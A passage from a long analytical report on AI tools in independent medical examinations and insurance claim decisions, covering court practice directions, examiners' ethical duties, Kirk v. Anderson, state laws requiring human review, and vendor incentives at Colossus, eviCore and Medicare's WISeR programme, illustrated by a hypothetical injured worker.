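- Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, issued a practice direction in November 2026. According to Irish Legal News' *NI*, it covers all civil proceedings, from the magistrates' courts up. The barrister John Keers, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*, welcomed its safeguards but called for clearer rules and practical support, particularly for people without lawyers.
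- In the Republic of Ireland, a High Court direction has applied to expert reports since September 2026. McNicholas (2026), in *AI in High Court Documents*, explained it to medical experts in negligence claims: generative AI may assist, but it doesn't dilute their professional responsibility.
- The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a direction in May that includes private experts and is built on principles such as accuracy and accountability.

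The Academy of Experts gives more practical detail than any of these, though its guidance is advice and not law. It sorts uses of AI by risk. For low-risk uses, experts may not need to tell anyone, but they should be ready to explain themselves under cross-examination. For high-risk uses, they should tell the instructing lawyers, make sure neither they nor the client object, and keep a written record that includes specific prompts.

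Nearly all medical examiners who let AI help them form an opinion would fall in the Academy's high-risk category, which covers uses that help an expert form an opinion likely to have an important effect on someone's health or finances. But the client paying the expert is the first to hear about the AI use. An insurer's lawyer could object to a tool that keeps pointing out evidence for Pruitt, and the Academy doesn't suggest asking Pruitt. It does tell experts to check whether they must disclose the use to the court or the other side, and says disclosure may be advisable even when the requirement is unclear.

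Applied to Pruitt's examiner, the English test and the Academy's tiers come out roughly like this:

| What the examiner uses AI for | Civil Justice Council's final test | The Academy of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing dictation | No declaration | Low risk |
| Summarising records for private reading | Declaration if the summary influenced the substance | Low for non-sensitive documents; high if it amounts to material analysis or involves sensitive personal data |
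| Drafting the history section | Declaration if AI wrote or influenced the substance | High |
| Drafting the answer on causation | Declaration | "Extreme", because the opinion must be the expert's own |
| Writing the whole report | Declaration | Prohibited or "extreme", even if the expert edits it afterwards |

### How far into a medical report

In medical reports, the most contested uses of AI fall between the records and the finished opinion. Under one position, AI may organise records and draft text, provided the doctor checks everything. Feinberg and Richardson's advice to California evaluators is close to this, since they expect evaluators to read all the records themselves but allow for the use of AI. Under a stricter position, AI may not contribute to the opinion at all, so it may not suggest a diagnosis, a cause or an impairment percentage, even for the doctor to reject.

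The argument for strictness is that a suggestion is hard to ignore. An examiner who has seen a program propose 5 percent impairment may well choose a figure closer to 5 than one who started from the examination. The doctor could still defend the figure sentence by sentence in court without knowing that the software's suggestion had been the starting point.

The argument against a ban is that it would also stop uses that help the court. An examiner could finish a draft and then ask an assistant for the strongest evidence against it. In Pruitt's case, the answer should include the years without treatment, which the examiner is supposed to consider anyway. Doctors already consult colleagues and journals without surrendering their judgment, and using a program to find a contradiction on page 480 is similar. Finishing the draft first matters a good deal because it makes it less likely that the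 software wrote the opinion.

The line between record-keeping and opinion is hardest to draw in psychiatry. An orthopaedic examiner can check a summary against a scan, but a psychiatrist's evidence is largely what the examinee said and how they said it, so a program that condenses a two-hour interview is already selecting which remarks matter. A doctor could call that record-keeping, but an opposing lawyer could fairly argue that it is the first step in forming the opinion.

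The Academy's guidance is inconsistent about whether AI may generate an expert's opinion. Its main text lists this as a high-risk use, which would make it permissible with safeguards, but its table of examples rates AI-drafted opinion as "extreme". The guidance does allow specialist medical tools to help inform an opinion, as a high-risk use that the expert must understand and validate.

There is much less disagreement about letting AI write the whole report. Vos called that unacceptable, and the Academy says nothing can justify it. Some experts seem willing to come close, however. In a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, 14 percent said they would accept an instruction if the solicitor insisted on supplying an AI-generated draft of their report. Kennedys' *AI*, a law firm's note on the survey, adds that Mr Justice Waksman, a senior judge, expressed concern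 about the figure at that year's expert witness conference.

The survey had 525 respondents, so 14 percent is about 70 people if everyone answered the question. Respondents chose to take part, and they were expert witnesses of all kinds, not only doctors. An expert who accepted the instruction might also rewrite every line of the draft before signing it. Even so, the draft would come from the side that wants to win, and the expert would start from that side's account of the case. Only 20 percent of respondents had used AI in their expert work, and 89 percent wanted specific guidance, most of which has appeared since.

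### A truthful declaration and a slanted report

Suppose Pruitt's examiner signs the kind of declaration that Smith described. It states that a program summarised the records, that this was an appropriate use and that the examiner checked the result. All of that could be true even if the summary opens with Pruitt's old back pain and doesn't mention her years without treatment until page nine. Her lawyer learns that the examiner used AI, but not whether the summary favoured the insurer. If the declaration doesn't name the tool, the lawyer can't run the same records through it to find out.

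The Civil Justice Council's group noted in February that bias from a model's training data may be harder to identify than an invented citation. The examiner may not notice a slant either. Experts can unintentionally favor the side that hired them, a tendency known as adversarial allegiance, and they can declare only what they are aware of.

Defenders of the duty reply that disclosure was never supposed to prove neutrality. Rule 35.3 applies to the opinion itself, so an examiner who overlooks material facts because a summary made them easy to miss has failed in the duty, however accurate the declaration. A lawyer who learns from the declaration that a program wrote the chronology can ask the examiner to find the years without treatment in the records and explain why the report passes over them. Nobody can prove that a human expert is neutral either, so courts question experts and discount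 those who can't account for their opinions, as the judge did in the Cornwall case.

The reply also deals fairly well with the complaint that no doctor can explain the inner workings of a language model. Few doctors could explain every step inside an MRI scanner, but they can say why they trust the scan and what they see in it. They can also compare a summary with the records it came from. However, checking 600 pages properly takes up much of the time the summary saved, and Vos warned that a model is more likely to miss the point as the material gets longer. If he is right, examiners most need to check summaries of the longest files, which are also the files they most want summarized.

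Honesty about using AI may also harm the examiner. An examiner who declares substantial use invites the treatment that the Cornwall social worker got, while one who decides that the software had no real influence avoids the subject. Kennedys' note quotes the survey's explanation for the low use of AI, which is fear of "inviting unintended criticism". The same fear could discourage disclosure. Smith's warning about cross-examination gives experts a reason to disclose, but only if lawyers ask about AI use and can get the evidence. Whether they can see an expert's prompts is a separate dispute.

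The reply is weakest for claims that never reach a court. Neither the file reviewer nor the IME doctor was giving evidence to a judge when Pruitt's insurer acted on their opinions. If she had been too tired or too short of money to contest the cut-off, nobody would have asked either of them how they used AI.

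## The view that the examined person must be protected

A wrong medical opinion can cost an examinee her income long before a court reviews it, and some people think this is reason enough to put her interests first. Joanne Pruitt chose neither the examiner nor the software and couldn't safely refuse the examination, yet she would go without wages and surgery while contesting a mistake. Insurers also lose money through errors when they pay for injuries that work didn't cause, but they spread those losses over thousands of claims.

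The argument requires people with this much power over someone who can't easily walk away to treat her with some care, including when software does part of their work. It doesn't require the examiner to take Pruitt's side. Some doctors have pressed for this care without reference to AI. A 2023 resolution before the American Medical Association called for "standards and safeguards to protect injured and disabled patients", and the association responded with its 2024 report on IMEs.

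### What an examiner already owes

*Work-Related & Independent Medical Examinations*, Opinion 1.2.6 of the American Medical Association's code of medical ethics, describes examiners as facing "a conflict of duties" to the patient and to whoever hired them. They have a patient-physician relationship limited to the one examination. Before collecting any health information, examiners should disclose that they are acting as the agent of the employer or other third party. They should also explain that they will assess the person independently and objectively, protect her confidentiality, and tell her about important incidental findings (problems found by chance). If she asks, they should give her reasonable help getting follow-up care.

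The association isn't consistent about the relationship. Its 2024 report denies that one exists and recommends that examiners have the examinee acknowledge this. The difference matters in court because a duty of care often depends on that relationship, but both texts ask examiners to tell the examinee much the same things.

The Australian Medical Association's *Ethical Guidelines on Independent Medical Assessments* (2010, revised 2015) also start from the position that no therapeutic relationship exists. Doctors must still treat the examinee with respect and dignity, and may not let anyone's interests, including their own, influence the opinion. They need the examinee's consent to the assessment and to sending the report to the party that requested it. The report should list all the information the doctor considered and state what further information would have strengthened the opinion.

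These are professional rules, and a medical association can't restore Pruitt's weekly payments. Whether she could get compensation from the examiner depends on her state's law.

### Kirk v. Anderson

Jeremy Kirk's case resembled Pruitt's. In April 2015, while he was working for a plumbing company, another driver rear-ended him at a stoplight. Broadspire, which administered claims for the workers' compensation insurer, arranged an IME through another company, and Dr Mark Anderson examined Kirk in October 2016. Anderson concluded that the accident had caused only a temporary neck strain, that Kirk had recovered as much as he would within three days, and that his other symptoms came from earlier conditions. Broadspire then denied him various benefits. Three years after the accident, the Utah Labor Commission found that the crash had torn a knee ligament, aggravated existing degeneration in his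 lower spine, and caused whiplash and a mild concussion, and it ordered the employer or its insurer to pay his past medical expenses.

Kirk sued Anderson for negligence and reckless conduct, and sued Broadspire as the company legally responsible for him. He sought damages for late and missing payments, distress from the delay, and the cost of hiring experts to rebut the report. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and in *Kirk v. Anderson* (2021) the Utah Supreme Court unanimously held that independent examiners owe examinees no duty to prevent harm resulting from a delay in proceedings. The justices upheld a dismissal at the outset of the case, so no court decided whether Anderson had been careless.

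The justices first held that Kirk was not Anderson's patient. Anderson had neither treated him nor agreed to, and had told him so. In Utah a doctor can owe a duty even to a non-patient if the doctor's act foreseeably causes harm. The court assumed that Anderson's report was such an act but still refused to impose a duty, for policy reasons. It saw no clear limit to the liability and thought it might discourage experts of every kind from giving honest opinions. It also valued examiners for their unbiased expertise, which leaves treating doctors free to be loyal to their patients. Workers' compensation law also has its own remedies for late payment. Finally, a general duty to the examinee would put examiners in an "untenable position", because they contract with a party whose interests may oppose the examinee's.

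The concern about discouraging doctors has some support. The American Medical Association's report describes a national shortage of qualified examiners, which delays decisions on examinees' care. But the court assumed that examiners are unbiased, which examinees often dispute.

Examiners in Utah still owe examinees some duties, including not physically injuring them. The justices cited a Michigan case in which a doctor allegedly over-rotated an injured shoulder. They didn't decide what happens if an examiner keeps quiet about a dangerous finding. The ruling binds only Utah's courts, although the justices found similar concerns in decisions from Michigan and Colorado. If a slanted AI summary led a Utah examiner to a wrong conclusion, the examinee would probably have no claim against the examiner for the delay. The court had no reason to consider the software's maker.

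### What the same duties would require of software

Neither medical association wrote its rules for AI, but most of the rules apply to it easily. Under the Australian guidelines, the doctor and the examinee each need the other's permission to record the examination. The rule for doctors would naturally extend to a program that listens and drafts the notes. Pruitt should know that the program is running, where the audio goes and who checks the notes.

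American states are starting to require consent to the use of AI in mental health care. A Maine law of April 2026 requires professionals to get consent before using AI recording tools (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). From January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain and document informed consent to services that involve AI. Both rules concern people receiving care, so a psychiatrist who examines Pruitt for an insurer might argue that they don't apply.

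Her consent also means little if she would lose the benefits by refusing. A fairer arrangement would let her decline the recording and still have the examination, with the doctor taking notes by hand. The Australian guidelines already take this approach to refused tests. The doctor respects the refusal, records it and explains how it limits the opinion.

Limits on reuse matter because a claim file can contain much more than records of a back injury, such as old prescriptions or a psychiatric history. A vendor might want to train a model on the file, and the insurer might want to use it to score Pruitt's next claim. The Australian guidelines have doctors warn examinees that anything they tell the doctor can't later be withheld from the requesting party. In its 2024 report, the American Medical Association advises examiners to disclose only what the purpose requires and to remove identifying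 details before releasing aggregate data. Applied to AI, this advice would rule out training on Pruitt's identifiable records without separate permission.

Software may also find something urgent, such as a radiologist's remark, on page 410 of Pruitt's records, about a possible kidney tumour that nobody followed up. An Australian examiner who identified a potentially life-threatening matter would have to tell her and contact her treating doctor. For less serious incidental findings, the Australian guidelines give the doctor more discretion, while under the American opinion examiners should report any important one. But both were written with an examination in mind. A file reviewer never meets Pruitt, and an adjuster's tool could raise the same alert when no doctor is reviewing the file. To protect her, a rule would have to require whoever sees the alert to pass it to a doctor, who could rule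 out a false alarm before telling her.

Pruitt can't object to a summary she has never seen. Access even to the finished report varies by jurisdiction, according to the American Medical Association, though in workers' compensation the report is typically part of the claim file. The association recommends telling examinees during the consent discussion that only the requesting party will get the results, unless a local rule requires otherwise. An AI summary arguably belongs on the Australian list of everything the doctor considered, and an examinee who saw it there could ask for a copy. The examinee's case for getting a copy is strongest if the examiner relied on the summary instead of the records.

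She would also need a way to correct it. Australian doctors may never amend an issued opinion, but they can write a supplementary report, so a judge can compare both versions. California is setting up a more formal route. According to the California Division of Workers' Compensation's *DWC Update* (2026), AB 1293 requires a process for a party to send the division's medical director a report it considers inaccurate or incomplete. The regulations are due by January 1, 2027. The California State Assembly's text of the act also calls for a template for evaluators' reports, which would be an obvious place to ask about AI.

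Correction works better for factual errors than for slant. Pruitt can prove the mistake if the summary gives the wrong year for her physiotherapy, but if the summary is accurate and slanted, she can only ask the doctor to address whatever it played down.

### Laws that require a person to decide

Legislators have mostly protected patients differently, by requiring a qualified person to make any medical decision that goes against the patient. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on group data, regulators may inspect it, and insurers may use patient data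 only for its stated purpose. Insurers must describe their use of the software in written policies that anyone can ask to see, but they don't have to tell patients when it was used in their cases.

SB 1120 covers health plans, and it covers disability insurers only where they pay hospital, medical or surgical expenses. It does not cover Pruitt's long-term disability policy, which replaces income. It also does not cover workers' compensation, where a separate California rule already allows only physicians to refuse treatment.

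Texas is stricter, and its law does cover workers' compensation. Under the Texas Legislature's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, a utilization reviewer may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Automated systems include software that only suggests or recommends a conclusion. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) describes this as requiring a trained and qualified human reviewer. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Workers' compensation legislation enacted* confirms that the law applies to workers' compensation medical benefits, and the state's workers' compensation commissioner regulates those reviews under the section in FindLaw's *Texas Insurance Code*. Denial notices must give the reasons, the clinical basis and the source of the screening criteria, but needn't mention AI. Texas also exempts administrative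 support and fraud detection, and an insurer could well describe a records summary as administrative support even if it shaped the reviewer's answer.

Most of the 2026 laws only stop insurers from relying on AI alone, and they apply to health coverage. The table combines details from Silverboard and colleagues, the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and Becker's list *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

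| Law and start date | Who must decide | What insurers must disclose | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395, June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional | The overseeing clinician's credentials, to patient and provider; how many denials AI aided, to the regulator | Health carriers, benefit managers and public employee plans |
| Iowa HF 2635, July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer; AI may do the first review | Reasons and criteria, but not AI use | Health insurers and review organisations |
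| Alabama SB 63, October 2026 | AI may not decide alone | AI use in the review; a yearly certification to the regulator | Health insurers |
| Georgia SB 444, January 2027 | A qualified human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | No explicit duty to tell patients or providers | Health insurers and review organisations |
| Utah SB 319, January 2027 | A person using independent medical judgment | AI use, to the state, providers and enrollees | Health insurers |

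Other states have passed similar laws. A 2025 Arizona law, covered by Fox News, requires a physician to review each medical-necessity denial individually. Starting in January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) requires a competent professional to review denials. Since June 2026, Maryland has required health insurers to report quarterly whether they used AI in adverse decisions. Illinois and Indiana regulate downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. Illinois expressly excludes workers' compensation plans from its rules.

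Florida came close to joining Texas with HB 527, which would have required qualified people to make any decision to deny or reduce a claim, including at workers' compensation carriers. A subcommittee approved the bill 18 to 0, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), but it died in the Senate's rules committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's page on the bill.

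Even the Texas law would cover only the refusal of surgery in Pruitt's dispute, not the IME doctor's answers on causation, work and impairment. A doctor already signs the IME report, so a rule requiring a human decision would add little there unless it also required careful checking. The AI developers' usage policies also add little there.

An older California rule, section 4628 of the state's Labor Code, does govern the evaluator's own work. Under it, no person other than the signing physician may take the complete history, review and summarise the records, or draft the conclusions, with limited exceptions (LegalFix, *CA Labor Code § 4628*, 2019). On a strict reading, that excludes AI summaries, though an examiner's lawyer could answer that a program isn't a "person". Feinberg and Richardson treat the section as a reason to disclose AI use and don't suggest that it bans such use.

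The rule entitles examinees to a doctor's own work, but disputes about human summarisers suggest that it can also deprive them of evidence they need. In *Sonnier*, a 2021 case, the California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board held an evaluator's reports inadmissible after the evaluator admitted that unknown people had summarised the records. In *Kiesha Birdsong vs. TalentBurst, Inc*, a 2026 decision, the evaluator testified that he had checked someone else's summary against the originals, and the board let the judge send the case back to him for supplementary reports. The defence had invoked section 4628, arguing that he could not fix his reports and that Birdsong should therefore "take nothing". The judge had already excluded her treating doctor's reports because of their signatures.

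The European Union gives individuals more direct rights. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, generally protects people from decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed under the exceptions for contracts or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A claims score that adjusters nearly always follow might count too, but a summary that a doctor reads alongside the records probably wouldn't.

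The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds human oversight and a right to an explanation for many systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public bodies use to decide on benefits and systems that price life and health insurance, but the list doesn't mention private insurers' handling of injury claims. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

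### Fair treatment and neutrality

The Utah justices' worry about a conflict of interest also applies to software. If an examiner, or an examiner's assistant, has to look after Pruitt, the opinion may become biased in her favor, and the insurer would be right to distrust it. The insurer is entitled to an honest finding that the herniation is old, if the evidence supports one.

Most of the demands on AI don't affect that finding. A doctor can tell Pruitt that a program is recording, warn her about the possible tumour and give her the summary, and still conclude that the accident only strained her back. Judges let people see and answer the evidence before ruling against them, and nobody considers that favoritism. The Australian guidelines likewise require examiners to respect the examinee without letting her interests influence their opinion.

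Some protections would go too far if lawmakers copied them into IMEs. SB 1120 requires that software not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Taken literally, that would count against an accurate finding that ends someone's payments. An assistant told to look for evidence that helps Pruitt would be an advocate, even if its developer called the instruction a safeguard. An instruction to flag any relevant record that the draft report omits would be fair to both sides, because it would bring up both her old physiotherapy notes and her years without treatment. Either party could also use California's planned process for challenging reports, and an insurer with lawyers and software to check every report may well use it more often than claimants do.

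## The view that the tool serves whoever buys and tunes it

Duties to the court or to the examinee apply to people and not to software. A program's output depends on what its makers trained it to predict, how the customer set it up and what the customer pays for. People who hold this view therefore look first at the contract. In Joanne Pruitt's claim, they would ask who bought the tools, who can change the settings, and what the vendor has to do to get paid.

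The argument doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. If an insurer thinks it overpays for back injuries, it has a legitimate reason to buy software that finds overpayments, as a vendor does to build it. But both have less reason to look for underpayments, because the people who were underpaid aren't the vendor's customers.

### Where the buyer's interest gets in

A developer has to choose an outcome for the model to predict, and the easiest choice is whatever the buyer has on file. Suppose an insurer wants software to value Pruitt's injury. The insurer has thousands of records of what it paid for herniated discs, so the developer trains the model on those. The model may accurately predict what this insurer usually pays, but that isn't necessarily what the injury is worth, since some claimants had no lawyer and took the first offer. Training on awards after a full hearing would give different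 figures, though few claims get that far.

Many tools produce a score, and somebody decides which score triggers action. An insurer that orders an IME whenever the predicted risk of a long disability passes 60 percent can get more IMEs by lowering the threshold to 40 percent. The model stays the same, so a test of its accuracy would not detect the change.

A template with "prior conditions" at the top and no heading for gaps in treatment would be enough to slant a summary of Pruitt's records toward the insurer. Report software may also supply default wording, such as "no objective evidence of ongoing injury," which a hurried doctor will probably leave in more often than they would have typed it.

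A vendor whose fee rises when the insurer pays less has a reason to choose the outcome, threshold and template that reduce payouts.

### Colossus

Colossus is a program that puts a value on injuries, and Allstate used it to guide settlement offers to people hurt in car accidents. The Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts* explains how insurers set up such systems, drawing on a critical report that the former manager co-wrote for a consumer group. Colossus has about 600 injury codes, each with a range of dollar values. An insurer that buys such software sets the initial values in a "benchmark session", using hypothetical claims and advice from adjusters who know particular regions. It may later adjust, or "tune", these values, perhaps leaving out unusual settlements. According to CLM, a claims industry association, Colossus doesn't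 assess liability or special damages such as medical bills, so it mainly values pain and suffering.

The choice of past claims can make a large difference. Suppose five people with injuries like Pruitt's settled for $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $140,000. The average is $50,000, but it drops to $27,500 if the largest settlement is left out as an outlier. There may be a good reason to leave it out, but the person who decides works for the company that pays.

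In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states after an 18-month examination by state regulators, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The examiners found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of earlier claims, according to ProgramBusiness. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported that Allstate's use of Colossus did not always account for regional differences or reflect recent settlements. But James Wrynn, New York's insurance superintendent, told reporters that "we found no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims" (FenderBender, 2010).

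Allstate agreed to notify claimants when it might use Colossus, to audit its use, and to tell adjusters clearly that they didn't have to base settlements on the program's figure alone. It also agreed not to pay adjusters extra for settling close to that figure, which matters because an adjuster who earns more by agreeing with the software is a weak check on it. The states planned to spend the money on training their own examiners.

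The Consumer Federation of America accused the regulators of ignoring evidence that Allstate, advised by the consultancy McKinsey, had deliberately cut payments to turn claims handling into a "profit center". It also objected that the agreement restricted who could see the findings and didn't cover the many other insurers using Colossus or similar programs. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the finding of "no systemic underpayment" depends heavily on what the examiners compared the payments with, and the restrictions kept outsiders from checking that comparison.

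### The threshold at eviCore

Insurers hire eviCore, a company owned by the health insurer Cigna, to decide whether they should pay for scans, heart procedures and other expensive care. It covers about 100 million people. In October 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published an investigation based on internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews, almost all of them anonymous.

According to former employees, an eviCore algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. It can approve requests automatically, but those scoring below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Insiders called the algorithm "the dial" because eviCore could move the threshold. Raising it from 75 percent to 95 percent would lead staff to review more requests and refuse more of them.

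In an invented batch of 1,000 requests, 600 score at least 95 percent, 200 score between 75 and 95, and 200 score lower. Raising the threshold from 75 to 95 doubles the number of reviews from 200 to 400. If the reviewers refuse 15 percent of the extra 200, another 30 patients get a denial letter, although the medical guidelines haven't changed. Those 30 refusals may all be correct under the guidelines, in which case the lower threshold was letting through 30 requests that didn't meet them. Either way, whether those patients get the treatment depends on a setting that they and their doctors don't know about.

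Some of eviCore's contracts paid a flat rate for reviews. Others, called risk contracts, made eviCore responsible for paying the claims. If an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and eviCore reduced that amount, it kept the difference or split it with the insurer. A former executive said the profit margins on these contracts were "exponentially higher". Sales staff promised insurers $3 of savings for each dollar they spent.

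Several former employees told ProPublica that eviCore sometimes adjusted the threshold without the client's knowledge, to increase savings that were too small to justify the contract. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, insurers could ask eviCore to refuse less, and it would move the threshold the other way. If these accounts are right, the tool served the vendor's need to keep its customers, which usually but not always meant serving the insurer.

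Cigna denied much of the criticism. A spokesperson told ProPublica that eviCore used algorithms only to speed up approvals, that it kept the teams handling algorithms and contracts separate from its reviewers, and that its work reduced waste and improved care. The company also said it did not interpret its guidelines differently for different clients. Even if all of this is true, reviewers can only deny requests that reach them, so the threshold could still affect the number of denials.

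ProPublica also reported the case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio maintenance worker and former welder. EviCore twice refused him a heart catheterisation, a test for blocked arteries. It later approved a cheaper stress test, and he died of cardiac arrest the day after having it. Three of the four heart specialists ProPublica consulted thought the catheterisation was appropriate, while the fourth would have chosen the stress test. The story does not show that the dial's setting affected Cupp's case.

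Regulators have had few grounds to act. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought moving the threshold didn't appear to break any standard, but he doubted that a company paid to reduce claims could review them objectively. Connecticut fined eviCore $16,000 in 2024 for more than 77 violations in 196 files.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026 the US government started paying technology companies directly for refusing coverage. The traditional version of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had rarely required advance approval. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), doctors in six states now need approval for certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, if they want to be sure of payment. If a doctor doesn't ask first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.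 Pruitt's claim is outside WISeR because workers' compensation pays for her care.

A different company handles the reviews in each state. The companies use AI, but a clinician must review every refusal, so Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, prefers the term "AI-assisted". Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors what their reviews cost, according to a legal analysis from the Senate record that Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the new companies a share of what Medicare doesn't spend:

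payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in that area on visits that include the treatment. The discount accounts for the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025, before the programme began. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed. If the benchmark is $8,000 and the discount is 5 percent, the company earns $1,900 for a refusal, or $1,710 with the lowest quality multiplier, and nothing for an approval. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide, calls this a departure from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict pay based on coverage decisions.

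CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the design by listing its safeguards. CMS requires human review, audits decisions, and can withhold payment or end a company's participation. The company loses its fee if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, or if the company approves the treatment when the doctor asks again. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each review, so it has some reason to get the first decision right.

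Resubmission is probably a stronger check than appeal because it is easier. But the company that refused the first request also decides the second one. If it approves within 120 days, it gives up the $1,900, whereas refusing again only means doing another review. CMS also limits how companies can adjust the exemption from review. Doctors who get at least 90 percent of their requests approved, over ten or more requests, can skip the reviews, and a company may lower that threshold but not raise it. It has little financial reason to lower it, since it earns nothing from exempt doctors.

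The first months went badly. In February CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and blamed a rushed start. In March CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington state. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained CMS's letters through a lawsuit, and Hanson (2026) describes them in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In an earlier batch of records, EFF found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix had refused more requests than it approved.

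The same records include some evidence that companies don't simply pursue fees. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which on paper meant giving up every fee. Accounts also differ on who makes the decisions. An unnamed engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees made the final determinations and that AI played little part. But in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, as Hanson reports. CMS's own guide also assigns the decisions to the companies' clinicians, so the engineer's account looks doubtful.

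The best evidence on results comes from researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there got 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) that use of other treatments didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

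Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the team couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The study also can't isolate the effect of the fee, because having to ask permission discourages doctors no matter who gets paid for the decision. WISeR pays nothing for a request that a doctor never makes, but eviCore benefits from such requests under its risk contracts because it gains whenever total spending falls. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, which used eviCore, requests for heart scans fell by 38 percent in little more than a year. An eviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", and ProPublica found doctors who blamed such drops on the difficulty of fighting the company.

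WISeR is still running in December 2026, but it may end soon. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up its repeal. The temporary law that funds the government expires on December 11, and Hanson expects opponents to try again in the next spending bill.

### What an appeal costs the vendor

It may seem that a vendor that loses its fee on appeal has good reason to be careful. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a vendor earns 10 percent of the price of each treatment it refuses, and the treatment costs $8,000. The fee is $800. If patients appeal 1 percent of refusals and win 80 percent of those appeals, the vendor loses its fee on 0.8 percent of refusals:

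$800 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.80) = $793.60

The appeals reduce the vendor's expected income by $6.40 per refusal, so the vendor keeps almost all the money however many refusals were wrong. The 80 percent figure may overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Other arrangements change the result by very different amounts:

| Arrangement | Vendor's expected income from one refusal |
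|---|---|
| It loses the fee if an appeal succeeds | $793.60 |
| A poor quality score also cuts its fees by 10% | $714.24 |
| It loses the fee and pays an $8,000 penalty if an appeal succeeds | $729.60 |
| Patients appeal half of all refusals, with no penalty | $480.00 |
| Auditors recheck a random 10% of refusals and overturn 80% of those; it loses the fee and pays $8,000 for each | $96.00 |
| It gets the same fee for every review | The same as from an approval |

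While only 1 percent of patients appeal, a penalty equal to the full price of the treatment does little to reduce the gain from refusing. Removing that gain would take a penalty of $99,200. With the random audits, $9,200 is enough, because an audit doesn't depend on a sick person having the energy to complain. (The audit row ignores the few appeals.) The auditor would have to be independent of both the vendor and the insurer. It should also check approvals, because otherwise a heavy penalty would push the vendor to approve anything doubtful, and the insurer would pay for treatment it doesn't owe.

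A flat fee is the simplest fix. It removes the direct reward for refusing, but the vendor still wants its contract renewed. Former EviCore employees described that pressure, and IME doctors face it too, though they generally charge a set fee whatever they conclude. An insurer could reduce the pressure by promising not to judge the vendor on savings, but it would give up one of its main reasons for buying the service.

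### Companies that sell to each side

None of the three cases involves an IME. Colossus puts a dollar value on car accident injuries, while eviCore and WISeR deal with requests for treatment, much like the review that refused Pruitt's surgery. The products that summarise records for examiners are newer, and their contracts are mostly private.

Wisedocs sells insurers, IME companies and law firms software that sorts and summarises medical records. It is paid to process files, so it has no obvious stake in what the examiner concludes. The buyer's influence would come through the summary template. If an IME company gets most of its work from insurers who prefer summaries that open with earlier injuries, it has good reason to ask for that layout.

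CorVel is closer to the decision. It administers workers' compensation claims for employers and insurers and sells related services such as bill review and utilization review, so it uses AI in work it does for the payer. A claims administrator keeps its clients partly by controlling their costs. That doesn't show CorVel's software is biased against claimants, but an employer comparing administrators will want to know how much each would save it, and Pruitt has no say in which one the employer chooses.

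On the other side, EvenUp sells to law firms that represent injured people. Its software drafts demand letters from medical records and bills. The letters openly take the injured person's side, but the customer is Pruitt's law firm, whose interests aren't quite the same as hers.

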